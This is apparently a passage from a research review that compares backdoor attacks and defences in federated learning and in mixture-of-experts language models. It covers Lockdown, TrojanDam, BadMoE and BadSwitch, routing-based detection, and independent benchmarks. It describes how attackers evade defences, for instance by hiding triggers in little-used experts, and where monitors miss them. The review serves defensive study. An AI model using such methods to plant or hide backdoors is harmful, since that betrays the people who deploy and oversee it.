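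| Accuracy, even data | 91.0% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 90.1% | 88.3% |
| Attack success, uneven data | 70.3% | 52.6% | 14.1% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Accuracy, uneven data | 89.1% | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.1% | 85.0% |

This network needed only a tenth of its weights to stay within about four points of the full model's accuracy, so most of its weights were spare. Removing a fifth of each client's weights did little against the backdoor, presumably because the attackers still had plenty of spare weights to use.

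Lockdown also held attack success to 2.6% or less against Neurotoxin, which avoids the weights that honest clients change most. Honest clients cast few votes for the weights Neurotoxin chooses. When data were uneven, heavier poisoning made the attack easier to stop. Attack success was 7.6% when attackers poisoned 5% of their data and 3.3% when they poisoned 80%. Huang and colleagues explain that an attacker with more poisoned data gets a more unusual mask.

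On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, attack success fell from 96.7% to 3.3%, but this means little because the undefended model was only 12.7% accurate.

### Attackers who stay inside the shared mask

The clients' masks hardly change under the default settings. In the first round of exchanges, a client swaps 0.01% of each layer's weights, and the rate then declines to zero. Over 200 rounds, the swaps add up to about 1% of the model, or roughly 4% of the client's mask. Compared with no swaps, even a tenth of the default rate reduced attack success from 49.4% to 5.2% with even data and from 85.3% to 8.5% with uneven data.

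These figures suggest that the backdoor of an attacker unaware of the defence depends on very few weights, which the other clients don't select. They also suggest a way around the defence, because a backdoor can evidently use the weights in the shared mask when it has no others. Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who never changes the original mask, and attack success rose to 63.5% with even data and 86.3% with uneven data. This attacker needs control of its own training, which most papers on federated backdoors assume, but no information from the server.

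Raising the initial swap rate to 10% cut this attack's success rates to 3.5% and 4.6%. At that rate, the honest clients' masks moved away from the original mask, so an attacker who kept to the original was outvoted. Accuracy fell by about one more percentage point.

Huang and colleagues found no remedy for an attacker who knows which weights will survive the final vote and trains only those. This attack succeeded 44.7% of the time when data was evenly distributed. They consider it unrealistic because the attacker would have to learn the other clients' masks or get the result of the vote from the server. That seems right at the high swap rate, but at the default rate an attacker can predict nearly all of the surviving weights from the original mask. This probably explains why refusing to change that mask worked so well.

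### Lockdown in other researchers' tests

Two groups with their own defences have since rerun Lockdown. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and averaged the results of three attacks. *DoBlock* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 20 clients, eight of them malicious, whose pictures differed in style. One test used digits from four sources, such as handwriting and house numbers, and the other used paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object.

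| Images | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Lockdown | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, Lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.7% | 6.9% | 89.5% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.5% | 27.4% | 64.3% | 62.9% |
| Digits from four sources | 99.4% | 32.1% | 82.0% | 53.6% |
| Pictures in four styles | 100% | 54.0% | 85.8% | 39.0% |

The CIFAR-10 result agrees with the original paper. On CIFAR-100, Huang and colleagues reported attack success of 1.9%, but they used a different network and a smaller share of attackers.

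The accuracy losses in the last two rows would make the model useless. A likely reason is that clients with different image styles need different weights, so many useful weights get fewer than half the votes. Attack success varied by source, from 4.3% on clean handwritten digits to 71.8% on house numbers.

Xu, Zhang and Hu also tested a federation of 100 clients in which the server picked 20 at random for each round. Lockdown failed, with attack success above 99.9% on both even and uneven data. Each client trained in only a fifth of the rounds, so its mask had fewer chances to change. The threshold may have mattered too. If a fifth of the 100 clients were malicious and the threshold stayed at 20 votes, the attackers could have kept any weight without honest votes.

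Both groups had an interest in showing that their own defence was better, and Lockdown has several settings that a rival may not have tuned carefully. The direction of the results is still plausible, because Lockdown's final vote depends on clients training often and needing mostly the same weights.

Tan and colleagues' own defence takes restriction further by keeping each client's classifier private and sharing only a small module that adjusts the style of the pictures. Attack success averaged 0.7% on the digits and 2.2% on the pictures, because the shared module gives an attacker very little to write a backdoor into. The drawback is that every client has to learn the main task from its own data.

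### Giving the spare weights something to do

Dai and colleagues argue that a backdoor survives in spare weights because honest updates do not counteract it there. Their server therefore trains those weights on a task of its own at the start of every round. The defense does not rely on identifying attackers, because even a good detector lets some malicious updates through and their effects accumulate. In one of their tests, the detector FreqFed initially caught more than 90% of the malicious updates, but the attack's success rate still reached about 40% by round 600 and later exceeded 90%.

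To support the premise, Dai and colleagues reran Neurotoxin with an attacker that took part in every round from round 800. After 80 rounds, excluding the busiest 10% of the weights gave an attack success rate of 66.4%, more than twice that of ordinary poisoning. Zhang and colleagues had found that excluding 15% or more of the weights usually shortened a backdoor's life, but in this test the attacker never stopped taking part, and it identified the busy weights from its own clean data instead of from the last combined update.

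The advantage did not last in longer attacks. After 600 rounds without a special defence, Neurotoxin's success rate with a trigger blended into the whole picture was 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for an attack that limited the size of its updates but did not choose which weights to change. With three other kinds of trigger, Neurotoxin did slightly worse than this simpler attack. Avoiding busy weights may help an attacker implant a backdoor sooner, but an attacker with enough time evidently doesn't need to.

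### One round of TrojanDam

The server has none of the clients' data, so it collects unrelated pictures whose true classes do not occur in the main task. For CIFAR-10, these came from CIFAR-100, which has photographs of other things. The server uses them in two ways:

- Flood images are the task that occupies the spare weights. The server adds random noise to each picture and gives it a random label from the main task, such as "ship" for a picture of a lamp. It draws new noise and new labels in every round.
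- Shadow images stand in for the clients' data. The server labels them with whatever the current model predicts, so training on them should hold the model's existing behaviour in place.

By default there are 800 flood images and 300 shadow images. A round then goes as follows:

1. The server calculates the slope of the loss for every weight twice, once on both sets of images together and once on the shadow images alone.
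2. It averages the difference between the two slopes over each convolution kernel, a small block of weights that acts as one filter, and ranks the kernels by the result.
3. It selects kernels from the top of the list until they contain 15% of the model's weights, leaving out the final classifier.
4. It trains only these kernels on the flood and shadow images, with a penalty for moving far from the current model.
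5. It sends the resulting model to the clients, who train as usual.
6. It shrinks any update larger than the average size of all the updates, and averages them.

The method looks for weights that a backdoor could use by finding kernels with a large difference, which matter to the flood task but not to the stand-in for the main task. However, the published formula keeps the signs of the slopes, so differences within a kernel can cancel out. A kernel whose differences are +0.1 for half of its weights and −0.1 for the other half would average zero and rank below a kernel with a uniform difference of 0.01. If the code follows the formula, the server will overlook some kernels that respond strongly to the flood images.

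The new labels matter because a network can memorise 800 fixed labels, and the flood images would then stop changing its weights.

Clipping handles attackers who try to overpower the server's training with large updates. If nine updates have size 1 and one has size 11, the average size is 2, and the server shrinks the large update to 2. If the limit were the median size instead, the large update would shrink to 1. In a 100-round test with an unusually aggressive attacker, attack success was 69.3% with median clipping alone, 52.5% with flood training alone and 18.9% with both.

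### Six hundred rounds of attack

In the main experiments, the server picked 10 of 100 clients for each round, and one of the ten was always malicious. Flood training began in round 400, when the model was about 78% accurate, and the attack began in round 430. Most attacks lasted 600 rounds. In the table, "clipping only" is the baseline, which also used clipping but had no other defence. BackdoorIndicator is an earlier defence in which the server plants a harmless mapping and rejects clients whose models preserve it too well. CerP and PFedBA are attacks that adjust the trigger to suit the model during training.

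| Attack | Trigger | Rounds of attack | Attack success, clipping only | Attack success, BackdoorIndicator | Attack success, TrojanDam | Accuracy, clipping only and TrojanDam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size-limited | blended | 600 | 78.7% | 43.3% | 9.8% | 89.7% and 88.5% |
| Neurotoxin | blended | 600 | 79.5% | 46.6% | 10.0% | 91.0% and 87.9% |
| Neurotoxin | natural feature | 600 | 64.4% | 51.8% | 14.9% | 90.3% and 89.4% |
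| Chameleon | blended | 600 | 78.9% | 40.8% | 22.6% | 90.1% and 89.3% |
| CerP | optimised | 100 | 79.1% | 41.7% | 30.8% | 90.2% and 87.3% |
| PFedBA | optimised | 100 | 97.5% | 96.6% | 36.0% | 87.2% and 86.6% |

Dai and colleagues describe the lowest attack success rates as close to random guessing, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes. The defence therefore left almost nothing of the backdoor when tested against Neurotoxin with a blended trigger. The loss of accuracy is less certain, because another of their tables lists the same two attack success rates for what appears to be the same experiment, but with accuracies of 90.4% and 89.0%. Those figures would make the loss 1.4 points rather than 3.1.

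The optimised triggers were more successful even though their attacks lasted only a sixth as long. The 36.0% for PFedBA was measured after 100 rounds and might well have risen further. If an optimised trigger relies partly on weaknesses the model already had, it may need little spare capacity.

Attack success also depended on the network. With the blended trigger and Neurotoxin, it was 27.7% on the larger ResNet34 and 25.4% on VGG16, but it was below 1% on both when the trigger was a natural feature. Uneven data caused no serious problems, and the highest attack success rate across nine combinations of data and attacker settings was 23.5%.

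When four of the ten selected clients were malicious, attack success was 15.6% if they used Neurotoxin and 29.6% if each trained on one piece of the trigger. Lockdown held a similar attack to 2.5% or less, but only a tenth of the clients in its test were malicious. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) found in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* that in undefended models trained on pieces, the best single piece worked 86% as well as the complete trigger in the median case. Testing a defence only on the complete trigger, as was done with Lockdown, could therefore miss a piece that still works. In their own test of one repair method, the pieces and the complete trigger lost effectiveness together.

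All the TrojanDam rates come from the last 20 rounds of an ongoing attack. They measure how well the defence holds back a persistent attacker, but not how quickly a backdoor fades after the attack ends.

### The server's pictures

TrojanDam needs suitable flood images. Dai and colleagues changed the source of these images while defending a CIFAR-10 model against Chameleon with a blended trigger, an attack that succeeds 78.9% of the time when clipping is the only defense.

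| Flood images | Attack success, shadow images from CIFAR-100 | Attack success, shadow images from a general collection |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| General collection | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| Handwritten characters | 65.0% | 72.1% |
| Random noise | 55.7% | 63.3% |

Handwritten characters gave less protection as flood images than pure noise did. Dai and colleagues say this is because the characters are nearly all black and white and vary too little. The choice of flood images seems to matter less for a character recogniser, where photographs kept attack success between 10% and 19%.

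CIFAR-100 is also unusually similar to CIFAR-10 for an unrelated dataset, because both contain small colour photographs in the same format. A server training a model on medical scans or bank transactions may have no unrelated dataset this similar to its own data, and the experiments cover only images.

More flood images give longer protection but lower accuracy. In the next test, the attack continued until it succeeded 35% of the time.

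| Flood images | Round in which attack success reached 35% | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 588 | 89.0% |
| 400 | 1,874 | 87.6% |
| 600 | 1,990 | 87.0% |
| 800 | 2,104 | 86.7% |

With TrojanDam running and no attacker, accuracy was 90.2%. Round numbers appear to be counted from the start of federated training. If so, and if the attack began in round 430 as in the main tests, 200 images held the attack back for 158 rounds and 400 images held it back for 1,444. Using 800 images added only 230 rounds and lowered accuracy by another point.

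The backdoor passed 35% in every case. Dai and colleagues criticise clipping and random noise for only slowing a backdoor down, but TrojanDam also only slows it down when the attacker never leaves. TrojanDam's delay is much longer, though, and may outlast the training of many models.

The share of kernels had a similar best value. With 400 flood images, protection lasted longest when the server trained 15% of the weights. At 25%, accuracy was almost two points higher, but protection ended about 540 rounds earlier, probably because the same images had to occupy more weights.

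An attacker who knows the method can run the same kernel selection with its own pictures and keep the backdoor out of the selected kernels, but honest training changes the remaining weights more often. After 500 rounds, this attack had a success rate of 19.7%, compared with about 10% for the ordinary attack. Dai and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises the trigger and also avoids the selected kernels.

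### Do larger gradients show that the capacity is full?

Dai and colleagues' direct evidence that flood training occupies spare capacity comes from a centrally trained ResNet18. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10 pictures, one on unrelated pictures with random labels and one on a mixture of the two. They then measured each weight's gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, on the same CIFAR-10 pictures. The copy trained on the mixture had about 800 weights with gradients around 0.07, while the other two had almost none. The researchers conclude that the mixture had activated redundant weights.

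A large gradient is still useful because an honest client's next update will change that weight and disturb any backdoor stored there. But it doesn't mean that the weight was spare and is now occupied.

Take a single weight w. Suppose the main-task loss is ½h(w − a)², so the main task prefers the value a, and the flood loss is ½k(w − b)². Training on both brings the weight to a compromise between a and b, where the slope of the main-task loss has size

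hk |b − a| / (h + k)

With k = 10 and a and b 1 apart, the slope is 5 if the main task depends heavily on the weight (h = 10) and about 0.01 if the weight is spare (h = 0.01). By this reasoning, the largest gradients should appear on weights that both tasks depend on, and a spare weight should have almost none even after the flood task has taken it over. The example is too simple to settle the matter, because flood training can also change the curvature h, but it shows that the measurement fits more than one explanation.

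The copy trained only on unrelated pictures had small gradients on CIFAR-10 even though it had never learned the main task, so gradient size is not a simple measure of how well the weights suit that task either.

The numbers are also small compared with the network. In the strongest setting, Dai and colleagues counted 140,000 "active neurons", which are weights with gradients above 0.05. They make up little more than 1% of ResNet18's weights. If these are the occupied weights, nearly all of the network's weights are still free.

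Pruning would better test whether flood training fills spare capacity. If it does, a defender should be able to delete fewer weights afterwards without harming the model's performance on the main and flood tasks together. It would also help to compare flood training with random changes of the same size to the same kernels, since Sun and colleagues removed attacks by adding noise to weights with low curvature. The results with different flood images suggest that disturbing the weights is not the whole explanation. All the images disturb the weights, but varied photographs protected the model far better than images of noise or handwritten characters.

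### New backdoors that displace old ones

A later defence suggests another explanation for TrojanDam's success. *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two different backdoors enter a model one after the other, the second strongly suppresses the first. Flood images with random labels resemble a large collection of small backdoors, and the server plants a new collection in every round. These collections could weaken the attacker's backdoor by displacing it, regardless of how much free capacity the network had left.

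Li and colleagues use the effect for detection. Their server plants its own backdoor, using unrelated pictures, and checks which clients return a model that no longer contains it. An honest client's training should leave most of the server's backdoor intact, while a malicious client's backdoor should erase it. BackdoorIndicator relies on the opposite pattern, where a malicious client preserves what the server planted. Both patterns can hold if the outcome depends on the target class, because BackdoorIndicator checks for a planted mapping that has the same target class as the attacker's backdoor.

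They also found that networks tend to assign many unrelated pictures to the same few classes, even when nobody has planted a backdoor. This bias caused BackdoorIndicator to flag honest clients as malicious. TrojanDam doesn't flag clients, but it labels its shadow images using the same kind of prediction. Dai and colleagues want those labels spread evenly over the classes, so a server whose model has a strong bias would have to collect many more pictures to find enough for the classes the model rarely predicts.

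## Backdoors in little-used experts of language models, 2025 and 2026

TrojanDam tries to keep a network's spare weights in use, whereas many recent language models leave most of their weights idle at any moment by design. In these mixture-of-experts models, the idle parts are whole subnetworks called experts, and two papers from 2025 hide backdoors in them. Both assume that the attacker controls the training or fine-tuning of the whole model and then passes it on to others, which is more control than an ordinary federated client has.

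### How a router chooses experts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called the router picks a few of many experts for each token. It gives expert e a score zₑ, keeps the k experts with the highest scores (the set T), and turns those scores into weights that add up to 1:

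wₑ = exp(zₑ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), summing over the experts j in T

output = Σₑ wₑ Eₑ(h), summing over the experts e in T

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, and Eₑ(h) is expert e's output for h. Suppose a layer has eight experts and uses two per token. The table gives invented scores for two tokens.

| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
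| Ordinary token | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Trigger token | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |

The router sends the ordinary token to experts 6 and 1, with routing weights of 0.73 and 0.27. It sends the trigger token to experts 8 and 6, with routing weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Expert 8 computes nothing for the ordinary token, and training on that token does not change the expert's weights. The same is true of a dormant neuron, but an expert is much larger. In Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer, each expert has about 176 million weights.

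### BadMoE

*BADMoE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) puts the backdoor in experts that a chosen task rarely uses. The attacker runs examples of the task through the model, counts how often the router picks each expert in one layer, and selects the two least-used ones. The attacker then finds a short trigger that the router already sends to those experts, and fine-tunes the model on poisoned examples, changing the selected experts but not the router.

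The first version of the paper tested three open models. Mixtral uses 2 of 8 experts per token, OLMoE uses 8 of 64, and DeepSeekMoE uses 6 of 64 plus two shared experts that process every token. The table gives attack success rates.

| Task | Attacker's goal | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeekMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | label "positive" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole film reviews (IMDB) | label "positive" | 98.4% | 100% | 99.9% |
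| News topics (AGNews) | label "sports" | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Emotions in tweets | label "anger" | 91.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Summaries of conversations (Samsum) | refuse to answer | 85.5% | 99.4% | 88.5% |
| Questions about a text (SQuAD) | refuse to answer | 74.4% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

On the summarization task, none of four older attacks succeeded more than 3.3% of the time. But those attacks trained different parts of the model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using idle experts.

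The backdoored models did better on ordinary inputs than the original models because fine-tuning had also taught them the task, so a model fine-tuned on clean data is a fairer comparison. On news topics, accuracy was 92.4% for the backdoored Mixtral and 91.3% for the clean one. A later version of the paper also tested the models on unrelated tasks, and the largest loss was 2.8 percentage points, for OLMoE on product classification. Of 2,464 inputs without the trigger, one activated the backdoor in DeepSeekMoE and none did in the other two models.

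### Do the experts have to be idle?

The later version includes several tests of whether dormancy matters. In one, Wang and colleagues compared backdoors planted in the least-used, moderately used, most-used and randomly chosen experts. The table gives average attack success over three runs. In the sentiment task, the trigger makes the model begin its answer with an insult.

| Experts selected | Mixtral, sentiment | OLMoE, sentiment | Mixtral, news | OLMoE, news |
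|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least used | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Middle | 96.2% | 74.7% | 97.6% | 91.9% |
| Most used | 84.5% | 94.7% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Random | 80.8% | 95.3% | 97.7% | 98.4% |

The least-used experts gave the most consistent results, but heavily used ones also worked well. Accuracy on ordinary news differed by less than one point between the four choices, so using little-used experts gave the main task little or no extra protection. Training all the experts instead of just two made little difference to attack success.

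On ordinary prompts, Mixtral's router sent about 20% of tokens to one of the two infected experts and 22% to the other. An even split would have given each 25%, so "dormant" is a misleading word for them. The word fits the OLMoE experts better, since they received 1.9% and 0.3% of tokens, compared with an even share of 12.5%.

The parallel with dormant neurons is stronger in another respect, because the backdoor depends on a few identifiable parts. When Wang and colleagues set the outputs of the two infected experts to zero, attack success on the sentiment task fell from at least 98% to 0% in all three models. Restoring the experts' original weights had the same effect, but doing either to two other experts had almost no effect. However, sending ordinary tokens to the infected experts never produced the insult, so the experts must also respond to something in the trigger itself.

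General defences removed little of the backdoor in Mixtral. The next table compares BadMoE's trigger with fixed triggers from three older attacks. In the later version of the paper, Wang and colleagues trained all four backdoors into the same experts.

| Defence | BadNets trigger | VPI trigger | Sleeper trigger | BadMoE trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Deleting words that look out of place (ONION) | 36.5% | 46.5% | 67.0% | 96.0% |
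| Fine-tuning on clean data | 90.0% | 76.0% | 86.5% | 98.5% |
| Pruning | 82.0% | 19.5% | 11.0% | 85.5% |

Wang and colleagues say that fine-tuning and pruning fail because the model makes little use of the infected experts on clean inputs. This cannot be the whole explanation, since pruning removed most of two other backdoors in the same experts. The choice of trigger evidently also matters, although each figure comes from a single training run.

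### Experts that are sensitive to the trigger

*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called BadSwitch, which first trains the model on data that is half poisoned. It scores each expert's sensitivity by comparing the expert's average gradients on triggered and clean examples, and picks the highest-scoring experts in every layer. A second round of training restricts triggered inputs to those experts, while clean inputs can still use every expert.

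The score resembles the one that Shi and colleagues used for individual weights. It adds the size of the difference between the two gradients to half the ratio of their sizes. The ratio is large for an expert that clean examples hardly train, so an idle expert can score highly, but an expert does not have to be idle to do so.

Across three models and four tasks, attack success ranged from 53% to 100%. Accuracy on the main task was sometimes much lower than after training on clean data. On news topics, it was 54.2% instead of 63.6% for DeepSeekMoE, and 75.0% instead of 88.9% for QwenMoE.

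The evidence that sensitive experts matter comes from Switch Transformer, a model that uses one of eight experts per token. On film-review sentences, the attack succeeded 90.4% of the time with three sensitive experts per layer, but 53.4% and 42.0% of the time with each of two random selections of experts. When triggered inputs could use all eight experts, it still succeeded 87.0% of the time, with slightly better accuracy on clean sentences. The 90.4% was also the highest result over ten passes of training, in which success fell as low as 69.9%. Restricting triggered inputs to the sensitive experts may therefore have added little.

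It is also unclear how the restriction would work after the attacker has released the model. The published rule sends an input to the sensitive experts if it contains the trigger, but an ordinary router does not check for triggers. Either the attacker has to change the code that runs the model, or the router has to learn during training to make the switch by itself. When Wang and colleagues retested BadSwitch on DeepSeekMoE without the forced routing, its average success rate never exceeded 9.3%. They had an interest in showing that their own attack was better, and they may have used less poisoned data, since they poisoned only 1% of the data in the first version of their paper.

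### The cost of deleting unused experts

A defender who does not know the trigger could delete the experts that clean inputs rarely use, as Fine-Pruning does with neurons. Wang and colleagues tested this and a milder method, which keeps all the experts but routes tokens away from the two least-used per layer in Mixtral and the eight least-used in OLMoE. The summary score measures word overlap with a reference summary.

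| Model | Defence | Attack success | Summary score | Accuracy on product categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | none | 100% | 38.2 | 74.8% |
| Mixtral | deleting experts | 0% | 29.8 | 46.3% |
| Mixtral | rerouting tokens | 18.0% | 36.0 | 56.3% |
| OLMoE | none | 100% | 31.6 | 52.0% |
| OLMoE | deleting experts | 0% | 5.9 | 24.0% |
| OLMoE | rerouting tokens | 0.5% | 22.1 | 47.0% |

Deleting experts removed the backdoor but ruined the models. However, the thresholds were extreme, because Wang and colleagues deleted every expert with below-average use in every layer. Average use is 25% of tokens in Mixtral, where each token uses two of eight experts, and 12.5% in OLMoE, where each token uses eight of 64. A lower threshold would presumably do less damage, but in Mixtral it could easily miss infected experts that handle a fifth of the tokens.

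The more basic problem is that an expert can be little used on one task and essential to another. In OLMoE, Wang and colleagues found two experts that handled only 4.5% and 9.9% of tokens on general instructions, but were the busiest in their layer when the model summarised conversations, handling 72% and 55%. A backdoor planted in these two worked 99.8% of the time on general instructions, and the summaries were as good as a clean model's. A defender who measured use on instructions alone might delete the two experts most needed for summarisation.

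*Exploiting the Experts*, which studies pruning as a way to copy part of a model without permission, also found that keeping only the experts for one task significantly reduced a model's performance, unless further training repaired the loss. Wang and colleagues' targeted repair avoids this loss by restoring two experts from a clean copy, but the defender first has to know which two.

### What routing records show

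An operator who doesn't know the trigger can still record how often the router picks each expert. These records don't help much in detecting BadMoE, because its trigger is only two tokens long and the other tokens in the prompt mostly keep their usual routes. Even when every input contained the trigger, the router used the infected experts less than the median expert in their layer.

Wang and colleagues also gave the defender a trusted copy of Mixtral for comparison. They scored detection on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means perfect separation. Two measures of changed routing scored 0.43 and 0.49, so they were no help in distinguishing the backdoored model from one fine-tuned on clean data. Measuring the size of the experts' outputs worked better, scoring 0.88 and flagging 55% of the test prompts with false alarms on 1%.

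Comparing weights with the trusted copy identified both modified experts. It did not show that the change was malicious, because honest fine-tuning changed the weights by similar amounts. A defender willing to lose the benefits of fine-tuning could restore the original experts.

Routing records are more useful against an attack that redirects entire prompts. In *Trigger the Straggler*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) alter only the router, to slow the service down rather than change the answers. Operators often spread experts over several processors, and the trigger sends most tokens to experts on one processor while the others wait. In Mixtral, the share of tokens going to the chosen experts rose from 23.4% to 94.5%.

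Their detector divides the load on the busiest processor by the average load and raises an alarm above 1.3. Ordinary traffic scored 1.04, and traffic in which every prompt contained the trigger scored 3.78. The detector caught the attack when at least 20% of prompts contained the trigger but missed it at 10%, where the score was 1.21. Retraining the router on ordinary text, with a penalty for uneven use of experts, brought the share for triggered prompts back to 24.3%. This repair may not help against BadMoE, because its malicious behaviour is stored in the experts.

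### Federated fine-tuning

There appears to be no published test of BadMoE or BadSwitch in federated fine-tuning, although *FLEx* (2025) proposes a way to fine-tune mixture-of-experts language models across clients. *FLEx* notes that combining all the weights of such a model would require too much communication. If a system does not exchange the original experts, a malicious client cannot change them for everyone else.

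If clients do share the experts, averaging would dilute the attacker's changes. What remained could last, as in a dormant neuron, unless other clients had tasks that use the expert or their training changed where the router sends the trigger. In one test of further training, BadMoE's backdoor in Mixtral still worked 92.5% of the time after three passes over 4,000 clean examples. However, that backdoor was complete before the test began, while a client in federated learning would have to build one up through averaged updates.

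Some federated designs might make the attack easier. In *Adaptive LoRA Experts Allocation and Selection for Federated Fine-Tuning* (2025), each client trains only one assigned expert, a small set of added weights, but also uses other clients' experts. Fewer honest clients would train the attacker's assigned expert, so they might dilute the attacker's changes less. This is an untested inference from the design.

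Research on backdoors in federated language models is at an earlier stage. *FedGraph* (2026) calls their effects underexplored and tests ordinary data-poisoning attacks adapted from centralised training. *IndexGuard* (2026) describes reliable defence as a largely open problem when clients train only small sets of added weights.

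## Independent comparisons and realistic conditions, 2022 to 2026

Most of the success rates so far come from researchers testing their own method, or a rival's, under conditions they chose. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts 14 attacks and 17 defences into one software package and compares a selection of them under the same conditions.

In the main image test, 100 clients held uneven shares of CIFAR-10, and the server picked 10 at random in each round. The attacker controlled 10 of the 100 clients, so each round included one malicious client on average, but about a third of rounds included none. The attack began once the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training. A second test used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each of 3,550 writers is a client.

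Dao and colleagues also found mistakes in published code. Most attacks added the trigger after the image was preprocessed, which an attacker with access only to the image could not do. A3FL's code allowed impossible pixel values in triggered images, and correcting this made the attack much weaker. Neurotoxin tested its backdoor on the same data used to plant it, so the long lifespans it reported may partly reflect memorisation.

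### Neurotoxin in other hands

In the BackFed tests, Neurotoxin and Chameleon backdoors were less durable when each malicious client used its own data than when the malicious clients all shared one dataset, as the original experiments assumed. Dao and colleagues attribute this to attackers with different data selecting different weights, so that together they change more of the weights that honest clients also use. This can't be the full explanation for Neurotoxin as published, because every attacker in a round selects weights using the same combined update. It does fit a version in which each attacker selects weights using its own data.

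How often the attacker takes part also affects how well a backdoor attack works. *DOPA* reports a retest in which Neurotoxin did much worse than in its original paper. In the retest, the server selected the attacker fewer than ten times in a 50-round window, compared with 40 rounds in a row in the original. Success improved significantly when the window grew to 100 rounds.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report even lower figures in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*. Their benchmark, FLPoison, covers 15 attacks and 17 defences in 2,040 combinations of settings. The attack success rates below are averages over all the defences. "BadNets" means ordinary poisoning with a fixed trigger.

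| Images | BadNets | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 73.3% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.2% | 25.5% |

The researchers think simple attacks succeed because they have few settings to adjust. On MNIST, Neurotoxin's average ranged from 15.2% to 74.6%, depending on the training algorithm and on how evenly the clients shared the data. But these figures measure whether a backdoor works, and Neurotoxin's main claim is about how long it lasts after the attacker leaves. Every client in FLPoison also took part in every round, so an ordinary attacker was never absent.

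Some backdoors in the BackFed tests lasted a long time without any special choice of weights. On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, a fixed trigger worked 58.2% of the time at the end of the attack, and its success rate stayed above 50% for another 263 rounds. On FEMNIST, the rate stayed above 50% for 48 rounds. In a next-word predictor and a tweet classifier, backdoors planted by model replacement still worked more than 95% of the time after 200 rounds of honest training. Reporting only Neurotoxin's lifespan would therefore overstate how much its choice of weights contributes.

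When the server used a small step size, adding only a tenth of the average update to the model, the backdoor took longer to enter but also longer to fade. Dao and colleagues recommend adding between 40% and 60% of the update.

They also tested IBA, which trains a second network to generate its triggers. IBA worked 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and showed no sign of fading, but its triggers already worked up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned the model. This supports the earlier suspicion that optimised triggers partly exploit existing weaknesses. A defence that only removes planted changes would not remove those weaknesses.

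Lian, Zeng and Wang found that many comparisons involving attacks that split a trigger among several clients did not isolate the effect of splitting, because the split attacks also used more attackers. In 875 paired training runs, adding attackers who all used the complete trigger raised success by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers changed success by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both attacks were tuned equally. Of the 19 studies they reviewed, 12 reported no attacker-free rounds after the attack, so those 12 cannot support claims about how long a backdoor lasts.

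### The defences under common conditions

The next table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 in the BackFed tests, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. In the last column, the malicious clients took part in only one round and enlarged their updates. The robust learning rate rule reverses the change to a weight when too few clients agree on its direction.

| Aggregation rule | Fixed trigger, repeated attack | A3FL, repeated attack | IBA, repeated attack | Fixed trigger, one enlarged attack |
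|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 96.9% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 90.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Median of each weight | 59.5% | 98.9% | 100% | 49.8% |
| Trimming extreme values | 82.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 31.9% | 100% | 75.8% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 64.5% | 60.8% | 0% |

Clipping stopped the enlarged attack completely but did little against patient attackers who sent updates of ordinary size. On CIFAR-10, Krum worked against the patient attackers but failed against the enlarged attack, because the enlarged malicious updates resembled one another more than the honest ones did. On handwritten characters, Krum stopped both. The robust learning rate reduced main-task accuracy on FEMNIST from 74.8% to 27.9% with no attacker present, although it looks like the best compromise if one considers only how well it stops the attacks.

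Defences that try to identify malicious updates did no better. BackdoorIndicator flagged 67% to 100% of malicious updates on CIFAR-10, but only 11% to 14% of the updates it flagged were malicious. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of all updates were malicious, so flagging clients at random would have been about as precise. On FEMNIST, in rounds with no attacker, it flagged 99% of updates. Multi-Krum detected 83% of malicious updates on CIFAR-10, but Dao and colleagues had supplied the number to expect in each round. On FEMNIST, it detected only 26% of malicious updates that used a fixed trigger.

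FLAME did well in one of the two benchmarks and poorly in the other. The FLPoison researchers recommend it, and in their tests on MNIST it cut average attack success from 76.7% to 22.2%. In the BackFed tests on CIFAR-10, when the trigger was fixed, it detected 11.5% of malicious updates, and the backdoor worked 84.2% of the time, more often than with no defence. FLAME groups similar updates, and the groups may be more stable when every client participates than when clients are selected at random. Neither benchmark isolates this effect, so an operator could not tell from these results whether FLAME would work in their federation.

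### Pruning is mostly missing

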